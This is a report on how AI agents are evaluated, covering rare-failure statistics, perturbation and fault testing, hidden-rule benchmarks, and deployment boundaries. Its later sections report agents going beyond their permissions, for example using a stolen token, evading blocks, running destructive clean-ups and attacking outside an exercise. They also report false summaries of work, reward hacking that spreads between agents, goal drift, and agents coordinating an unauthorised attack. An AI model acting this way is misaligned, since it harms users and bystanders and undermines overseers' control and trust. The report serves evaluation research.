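### Clean runs and untested requests

The limit of $3/n$ applies only to the conditions the test sampled. Suppose one airline customer in 500 is travelling with a relative of the same name, and the agent always cancels the wrong person's ticket in these cases. A tester writes 30 tasks, none of which involves such a customer, and runs each one 100 times. All 3,000 runs succeed, so the tester reports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, although the true rate is 1 in 500.

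The 3,000 runs cover only 30 requests, so they are a large sample of the agent's randomness on those requests but a small sample of what customers ask for. If the tester had drawn 3,000 different requests at random from real traffic and run each once, about six would have involved namesakes, and the chance that none did would have been about 0.25%. For a fixed number of runs, testing new requests is therefore usually better than repeating old ones for ruling out rare failures across everything customers ask.

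Even a random sample of today's traffic provides no information about next year's customers. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about field records. A list of incidents can show what causes failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many tasks or hours of use the list covers.

### Looking where failures are likely

Manufacturers run a part hotter, faster or under a heavier load to learn sooner how it will fail after ten years. Pan and colleagues list the equivalents for AI systems as more intensive use, difficult or corrupted inputs, and harsher environments. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to the test budget, moving runs towards the kinds of task where serious failures seem most likely. Its aim is to discover failures, weighted by their consequences.

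A search like this finds failures in fewer runs but overstates how common they are, so the tester has to correct for how often the targeted requests occur in ordinary traffic. Suppose disputed refunds make up 1% of requests, and a tester spends 1,000 of 2,000 runs on them and finds 20 failures. The agent fails in 2% of disputes, which adds 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, to the overall failure rate. Finding 20 such failures in ordinary traffic would have taken about 100,000 runs. But the targeted runs don't test for problems the tester did not suspect, so even if the other 1,000 runs are clean, the failure rate on the remaining 99% of requests could still be as high as 0.3%.

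Importance sampling uses the same kind of correction on the model's own randomness. The tester alters the model so that it fails more often, samples from the altered version, and weights each failure by how likely the original model was to produce the same output:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $f(y_i)$ is 1 if output $y_i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models produce $y_i$. If the altered model produces a certain harmful output once in 100 samples and the original produces it once in a million, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

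*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that deliberately unsafe versions of a model gave accurate estimates with 10–20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough for harmful outputs with a probability of around 1 in 10,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained small changes to a model's weights that made a chosen event more likely. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates for such events fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Estimates this rough are often still good enough to distinguish a negligible risk from an unacceptable one.

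Neither result carries over easily to agents. The models Yang and colleagues used had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the event in their most striking tests was the appearance of particular tokens. The weight $p/q$ is a product of the ratios for every token, so small differences multiply. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% per token in the same direction, the weight reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, and an agent's trajectory can be far longer. One of the original model's ways of failing may also be rare or absent in the altered model, in which case the estimate will usually be too low.

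*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate rare failures without altering the model. The method starts many outputs at once, pauses at intervals, and uses signals from inside the model to shift the sampling budget towards the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to end in the failure. It was more efficient than plain sampling on both small and large models, but it too depends on detecting an approaching failure, and the tester needs access to the model's internal activity.

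### Extrapolating from milder cases

Another approach is to measure how close the agent comes to failing and extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model responds to each test prompt with the unwanted behaviour, which is informative even when no failure has appeared. On a suitable scale, the ten highest probabilities lie roughly on a straight line, and they extend this line to forecast the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

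For instance, suppose the model misbehaves with a probability of at least 1 in a million on the most dangerous 1% of prompts, and at least 1 in 10,000 on the most dangerous 0.1%. The negative logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step in rarity. This gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

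Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their worst-prompt forecasts for such requests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. They caution that a forecast based on ten values depends heavily on which prompts were in the test.

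The method has a more serious weakness when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, like the 30 airline tasks without namesakes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that forecasts can be far too low in such cases. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts flagged as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

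Extrapolating between models carries a similar risk. A LessWrong post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, mixes a model with a less safe one, measures the failure rate in mixtures where failures are common, and extrapolates to the original model. On the small model Qwen 3 4B, this took 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling. A commenter objected that the two models may fail in different ways. If the less safe model's most common insult is "numbskull" and the original's is "buffoon", mixing in more of the less safe model makes only "numbskull" more frequent, and the extrapolation misses most of the original's insults.

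Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare inputs, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed. They propose retraining the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against it. Most companies that buy an agent and most outside evaluators cannot use this approach because they cannot retrain the model.

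## Testing in unfamiliar and changing environments

Estimates of rare failures assume that an agent will keep meeting the conditions its tests sampled. In use it will also meet conditions that no test contained, and what an evaluator can do about them depends on how unfamiliar they are:

- Known conditions in a new combination: the airline has tested its agent on phone calls, on family bookings and with a slow reservation system, but never on all three at once.
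- A known kind of change at a new strength: the airline tested the agent with one tool call in ten failing, and during an outage half of them fail.
- A condition nobody listed: an ash cloud closes half of Europe's airports, and the airline's policy has no rule for it.

### Combinations of known conditions

Suppose ten conditions can vary and each has three settings, such as a tool that is working, slow or failing. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, far too many to test. Far fewer tests are needed to cover every pair of settings from two different conditions. There are 405 such pairs (45 pairs of conditions, each with nine pairs of settings), and each test covers 45 of them. A set of tests that includes every pair at least once is called a covering array. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 14 tests as the smallest possible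 array for this case.

The US standards agency NIST explains the idea with four conditions that have two settings each, where five tests do the work of 16. Applied to the airline, its array looks like this:

| Test | Channel | Booking | Reservation system | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone | Family | Normal | Usual |
| 2 | Phone | One person | Slow | Revised |
| 3 | Text | Family | Slow | Revised |
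| 4 | Text | One person | Normal | Revised |
| 5 | Text | One person | Slow | Usual |

If the agent fails whenever a customer phones about a family booking, test 1 exposes it. But no test combines a phone call, a family booking and a slow system, so these tests would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

Covering arrays work only if most failures depend on a few conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) presents evidence that this is true of conventional software. In 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw depended on four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods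 for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs alone is not enough, and recommends covering every combination of four to six conditions for strong assurance.

The results are less encouraging for the system most like an AI agent, NASA's Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two kinds of fault in its planning software, but only about half of the faults in that software's engine and interfaces.

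Kuhn and colleagues add that the method suits software whose inputs have few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Agents meet neither condition, because customers can word a request in endless ways and the order of events matters. For example, a timeout just after a cancellation may lead the agent to cancel something else, though a timeout before it may be harmless.

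One run per test is also too few, because an agent's behavior varies randomly between runs. If a certain pair of settings makes the agent fail one time in five, a single run with that pair misses the problem 80% of the time. Running each of the 14 tests 14 times reduces the chance of missing it to under 5%. This takes 196 runs, still far fewer than 59,049. When a test fails, it contains 45 pairs of settings, and the evaluator has to change the settings one at a time to find the cause.

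### Changing the environment on purpose

Evaluators usually test how an agent copes with change by altering one part of an existing task. They call the alteration a perturbation if a competent agent should still be able to do the task.

Renaming is the simplest kind of change. Rabanser and colleagues' mild setting changes `reservation_id` to `reservationId`. The medium setting also changes date and time formats, and the severe one abbreviates `flight_number` to `flt_no` and "basic economy" to "Y". A program translates the agent's calls back to the original names, so the database stays the same. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) also adds outdated examples to tool descriptions and offers the agent extra tools that sound similar to the right one.

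Evaluators can base the changes they test on real ones. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) draws eight kinds of change, including moved web addresses, new login methods and withdrawn functions, from software maintenance failures and published change logs.

To test how an agent handles tool faults, developers need a program that intercepts its tool calls. In one variant from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), the first call returns a timeout message, and the test shows whether the agent recovers. Few developers run such tests. Huo and colleagues report that agent frameworks rarely let developers inject faults, and that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects target security, performance, resilience or similar requirements.

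Changing a rule may also change the right answer. If an airline shortens its cancellation window from 24 hours to 12, a customer who booked 19 hours ago no longer qualifies, so the evaluator must change the answer key to a refusal. Testing the agent under both rules shows whether it reads the policy or follows a rule it remembers from training.

In most benchmarks, the environment changes only when the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and a clock that keeps running while the model generates a response. Friends reply to messages, appointments change and, in some versions, spam arrives and tools fail. In one task, the agent must message colleagues about who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks, a weakness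 that a test with a frozen clock would have missed.

### Checking that the altered task is still possible

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) creates task variants by changing one of four things that an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the tool descriptions. Each change removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or inserts an error, which gives 12 kinds of variant. One language model writes the variant, and another checks that only one thing has changed, that the goal is the same and that the agent can still succeed. This check is meant to catch careless changes that make a task impossible, since the agent would otherwise be blamed for failing.

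If a variant leaves out necessary information, the agent has to ask for it. In a task about a company takeover, for example, the notes omit a figure for the buyer's valuation. The correct answer stays the same, but the agent cannot calculate it without that figure.

The researchers tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal tasks, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which uses a range of everyday software. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from 88 to 47, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped only from 84 to 80. Each task is worth four points, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but a 41-point fall is unlikely to be. A model that held up well on one benchmark often did not on the other, so a robustness score from one environment is a poor guide to robustness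 in another.

As with tool faults, the least visible changes can do the most harm. For the model Hunyuan-3-High, falsifying a tool's description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The tool still ran without error, so the agent had no obvious sign that the description was wrong. The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original, and found that the model rarely questioned the altered information.

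### Changes stronger than the tests

An agent that copes with a mild change may collapse under a stronger one of the same kind. Suppose a task needs 30 tool calls, and the scaffold retries a failed call up to three times. If each attempt fails independently with probability $f$, the agent loses a call only when all four attempts fail, so its chance of getting through the task is

$$P = (1-f^4)^{30}$$

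An agent that must complete 30 steps, with up to four independent attempts at each, finishes the task 99.7% of the time when 10% of attempts fail and 95% of the time when 20% fail. Its success rate drops to 46% when 40% of attempts fail and to 2% when 60% fail. Because a small decline can precede a steep one, evaluators should keep increasing the strength of a disturbance until the agent fails, even past the level they expect in use, so that they know roughly how much margin they have.

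The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen without that margin. Kuhn and colleagues point out that one unusual condition, a horizontal velocity higher than the earlier Ariane 4's, was enough to cause the software failure.

### Environments with hidden rules

Evaluators can't write tests for conditions they haven't thought of, but they can put an agent in an environment without telling it how the environment works and see whether it finds out.

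Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built four such environments for *OdysseyArena*. In Turn On Lights, the agent must turn on every light in a network, but switching one can change others according to hidden logical rules. AI Trading hides how market factors move share prices. In Energy Dispatch, the agent runs a power grid whose wind and solar output follow hidden cycles, and repeated shortfalls end the run. In Repo System, the agent must install compatible versions of software packages without a list of which ones work together, and installing one package may remove another.

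The standard test has 30 tasks per environment, and each model attempts each task four times. The limit is 200 actions in the lights environment and 120 in the others. The table gives average success rates, except for trading, where it gives average profit.

| Environment | People | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turn On Lights | 81.7% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| AI Trading (profit) | 92.6% | 67.7% | 17.3% |
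| Energy Dispatch | 25.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Repo System | 77.5% | 65.8% | 62.5% |

The researchers' description of even the best models as far below human level is true of the lights but not of Energy Dispatch, where Gemini did slightly better than people. Gemini's 36 successful runs there came from only 11 of the 30 tasks, whereas people's 30 came from 18, so people could solve more of the tasks but less consistently.

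Leading models succeeded at Turn On Lights almost every time when given the rules, so the hard part was discovering the rules rather than using them. In 47 failed runs by Gemini, the researchers found too little exploration in 38, memory problems in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in only two.

The scaffold may have caused some of the memory problems. It kept a record of actions and results but deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so an agent that had formed a theory about the lights at step 12 had to reconstruct it at step 13. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

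A hidden-rule test can still reward prior knowledge if its contents are familiar. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the logs of a guessing game about a hidden Pokémon and asked which candidates fitted all the clues. With real names and attributes, GPT-4.1 got about 30–40% right on the shorter logs. When the researchers replaced the names with codes such as "Item_84", nearly every model's score fell to almost zero. The models apparently relied on what they already knew about Pokémon.

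### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in a small interactive game with no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the agent acts compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in March, presents it as a test of adapting to "unknown unknowns". At launch, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%.

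Six months later, models had almost caught up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September on the standard setup, which lets a model choose what notes to keep as it plays. The same model scored 99.9% with a setup from OpenAI, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

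| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| March 2026 | Best frontier model | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two results differ by about 30 points because of the software around the model, so a company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra in its own scaffold may get a different score from both.

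### Does success on designed novelty carry over?

A perfect score is hard to dismiss as memorisation, because the agent has to explore each game and infer its goal. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of how each game worked, a skill that looks useful elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that this is impressive, but he says the key question is how robust the skill is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

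OdysseyArena gives some reason to share his doubt. At its highest reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 27.5% on the lights, compared with 18.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the software packages, it scored 18.3%, compared with 48.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If skill at discovering one set of hidden rules does not transfer reliably to another set by the same designers, it may not transfer to an airline either.

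Developers can also prepare for a style of puzzle without seeing the actual puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 paper acknowledges that earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks became vulnerable to overfitting as training data began to target them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. A system built for the contest can evidently score well, but its score doesn't show whether it could handle an ordinary office task.

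The most important difference may be that an agent in these games knows from the start that it does not know the rules. In the ash-cloud example, the agent has no sign that its usual rules no longer fit. A customer asks for a refund on a 30-hour-old booking, and the written policy appears to rule it out. An agent that excels at exploring strange games could still refuse that customer without questioning the policy. A more relevant test would give the agent a long series of ordinary requests, change something important without warning, and count how many more requests it handled before noticing.

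### Restricting where a system may operate

Developers can also keep a system out of environments they have not tested. Makers of driverless cars define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. It can specify areas, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. If a fully driverless car is about to leave its domain, it has to reach a state of minimal risk by itself, for instance by pulling over.

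The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with the situation. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can remove a known hazard by improving the system or limiting the conditions in which it operates. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, using simulation, test tracks and supervised driving, until they have good evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

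Statistics can help to estimate how much is still unknown. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{events recorded}}$$

If an airline sorts 5,000 logged customer requests into kinds and 40 kinds appear only once, about 0.8% of future requests will be of a kind missing from the log. This estimate depends on how finely the airline sorts the requests, and it assumes customers will keep asking for similar things. It also doesn't show which new kinds will be dangerous.

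Several of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit to exclude freeways, calling its driverless operations there an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country for the second time that year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas and that its cars continued to work on city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

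A good average safety record did not rule out this hazard. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Roadworks were also a familiar condition by the time the regulator acted, but the system did not handle them reliably.

The regulator's ban on freeways rules out many safe journeys, but it sets a boundary that a car can detect by using a map. A narrower rule against entering closed roadworks would have worked only if the car recognised the closure, which the system had failed to do.

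### A boundary for a software agent

The airline could define a similar domain for its agent: text conversations in English, bookings for up to four people, refunds below $1,000, and the policy and tool definitions in force during testing. Anything else would go to staff.

The scaffold should enforce as much of this as possible with ordinary code. Before each cancellation, it can count the passengers, check the amount and compare the current tool definitions with a saved copy. These checks do not depend on the model's judgement, but they would not catch the ash cloud, which leaves every field in the database looking normal. To catch that, the airline could compare new requests with those in its tests and look for sudden changes, such as ten times the usual number of cancellations in an hour. It can also tell the agent to stop when it gets an unexpected result. AgentPerturb suggests that this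 instruction should only be a backup to the other checks, because the model it examined most closely usually treated what it read as correct.

The agent also needs a safe way to stop. If it reaches the boundary after cancelling a family's old flights but before booking the new ones, stopping at once leaves the family stranded. The agent should secure the new seats before giving up the old ones, or hand the case to a person before making any change it cannot reverse.

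Evaluators can test all this by mixing requests from inside and outside the domain. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes a benchmark, Bench2Robust, that also tests whether agents give up sensibly, by including episodes in which success is no longer possible. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* tests for false alarms by including harmless edits alongside real changes, because a detector that reacts to every edit is of little use. For the airline, the test should count the outside requests the agent tried to handle, the ordinary ones it passed to staff unnecessarily, and the bookings it left half changed.

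## Testing what agents do on the way to a goal

An agent can complete a task correctly and still do things along the way that its owner would never have allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model and the tests OpenAI ran on it, gives an example from a simulated task. A user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent searched a running service's settings, found the service's secret access token, and used it to read Slack messages as if it were the service. Nothing in the conversation gave it permission to do this. A grader that checked only whether the agent explained the duplicates could have passed the run.

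To observe such conduct, a test has to give the agent an opportunity to misbehave and keep a record that would reveal it.

| Conduct | What the test must set up | What it must record |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | A barrier between the agent and its goal, a way round it, and a permitted way to stop or ask | Everything the agent tries after meeting the barrier, including failed attempts |
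| Damage outside the task | Other people's files, bookings or machines within the agent's reach | The state of those things before and after the run |
| False report | A step the agent cannot complete, such as a search with a broken tool | The agent's final message, alongside logs of what it did |
| Cheating | A task that is very hard or impossible to do honestly, and a shortcut that would score | The agent's commands and code, and whether it reported the problem |
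| Drift from the goal | A long run in which something pulls the agent towards a different goal | Every decision, and when in the run the agent made it |

### Barriers, bystanders and shortcuts

OpenAI built two tests that begin after an agent has met a barrier. In the first, the environment has denied the agent access, for instance with an error message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do what was forbidden in 64% of runs, and its successor, Astra, did so in 19%. In the second, another model has reviewed one of the agent's commands and blocked it as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Because Sol's rate was more than ten times as high in the first test as in the second, testing only one kind of barrier could give a badly wrong picture of how an agent treats restrictions in general.

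Agents can most easily cause damage outside the task when the right and wrong targets look alike. OpenAI placed agents in simulated email, browsing and sales software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs and Astra in 3.4%. When the agents also received the written policy on when to ask for confirmation, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. Forkast reports a case from Sol's system card in which the model ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user had not named. Checking only the machines in the request would have missed this, so the record has to cover more than the task itself.

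Detecting false reports requires comparing what the agent wrote with what it did. Digital Applied (2026) summarises an Anthropic test in which a model describes a coding session that ended with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

To test for cheating, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure outside the exercise. Evaluators call this kind of planted temptation a honeypot. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. Because OpenAI chose these problems for their difficulty, the 55.4% rate is not an estimate of how often Sol cheats in ordinary work. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) applies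 the same idea to machine-learning work, where an agent can raise its reported score by tampering with the evaluation code instead of improving its model.

An agent that refused every request would do well on most of these tests. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by including both harmless and harmful tasks in its simulated environments. Each task, whether it is adding a calendar event or leaking confidential data, has a list of the tool calls that would complete it. An evaluator, which can be another model, compares the agent's trajectory with the list to produce one score for usefulness and another for security. The airline could do the same by pairing a customer who wants to cancel her own booking with one who wants to cancel a stranger's. But the list for a harmful task describes only one way to cause the harm, so the evaluator also needs to recognise others.

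### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its original instructions. Each step may look reasonable on its own, which makes drift hard to see in a short test.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal in a simulated investment firm. The agent manages a portfolio in quarterly steps, with instructions to pursue a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives news articles and emails that favour a competing goal, such as profit, but contain no instruction to change course. Every stock serves one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following.

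The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without it:

$$D = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks matching its assigned goal. An agent that invests 80% this way without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 over 30 quarters, repeating each test with 20 random variations. When the instructions only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

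In a second, harder design, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, notice when the fund reached a target, and then switch to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought during the profit phase than at choosing new ones, so a test that recorded only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

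To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one long, meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not enough to explain it. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift grew with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue the patterns in their own record, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

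The simulation is also simpler than real work, with only two goals and constant pressure. Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare newer models, because the best of the four models already hardly drifted.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, resist the original pressure, with almost no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. All the models took over the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might produce a different ranking.

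Agents often take over work that another agent started, such as when a company changes models halfway through a project or a cheap model hands a difficult case to a better one. A suite in which every run starts with an empty history doesn't test this. For the airline, an evaluator could start some runs with a transcript in which another agent has already waived the cancellation policy twice.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studied the same question in software projects. A coding agent received 12 requests in random order, along with a standing instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite value. GPT-5 mini made no deliberate violations at first, but by step 9 it was breaking the speed instruction in all ten runs, so a test with only one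 request would have missed the violations.

When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted from their instructions, they mostly drifted towards security and privacy. Some of these violations may be what a sensible engineer would want. For example, one instruction told the agent to write passwords directly into the source code. The test measures whether the agent obeyed, so the evaluator still has to decide whether it should have obeyed, refused or asked. Grok Code Fast 1's drift was more worrying because it sometimes exported personal data without anonymising it, despite an instruction to protect privacy.

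### Agents that see each other's work

Agents can also pick up misconduct from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and allowed the agent to stop and explain the problem instead.

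Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 (44%) to cheat, even though their file was empty and so contained no example of cheating. In an experiment where Vaid controlled the file's contents, adding one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. A test that omitted either the acceptance rule or the example would have found much less cheating.

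Cheats spread even when they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater raised the share of cheats to 30% three rounds after it first appeared. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12%.

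The evidence on whether the cheating habit lasts is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, whereas every other model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. The 94% is not a general rate for AI agents, because GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for about four-fifths of the agents in the study, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

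Testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem, which is how agents behave after seeing another agent's cheating accepted. Suppose 16 agents share a record and each has a 7% chance of cheating on its own. If they act independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one cheats in the first round, and if an automatic check accepts its work, the other 15 can all see it. Single-agent tests would measure the 7% rate but not what the other agents do next. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. Evaluators would need to compare behavior under at least three versions of the record: one that is empty, one with only honest work, and one containing an accepted cheat.

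Agents that evaluators intend to test separately may end up acting as a group. METR (2026) investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents working on ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated through an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes from this and two other incidents that safety properties of single agents often don't carry over to groups.

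### Automated auditing

People can write only a limited number of temptations and conflicts by hand. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in 2025, automates much of this work. A person describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditor model writes the instructions for the model under test, plays the user, and makes up the results of tool calls. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model reads the transcripts and scores them for behaviour such as deception.

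The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used a version called Inspect Petri to test Astra before its release. In the scenario, the agent is working on a difficult cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated every tool call, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

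Such comparisons are easy to run in simulation, because an evaluator can change one sentence and repeat the scenario hundreds of times. The result also shows how much a wider range of scenarios can matter, since Astra never attacked the honeypot in OpenAI's own test but went outside the exercise in 12% of runs in AISI's testing.

An auditor model is still limited by what it and its users think of. If nobody suggests that agents might set up a message board, the auditor may never create a scenario in which they could. AISI acknowledges that its tests covered only a narrow range of undesired behaviour. A typical audit also tests a single model, and its transcript is usually much shorter than one from a project lasting days. The judge can miss violations too, as Claw-Eval found with its own model judge. Because an audit searches for likely failures, it overstates how common they are in ordinary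 use.

A summary score can look reassuring despite these gaps. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5. It also reported in the model's system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

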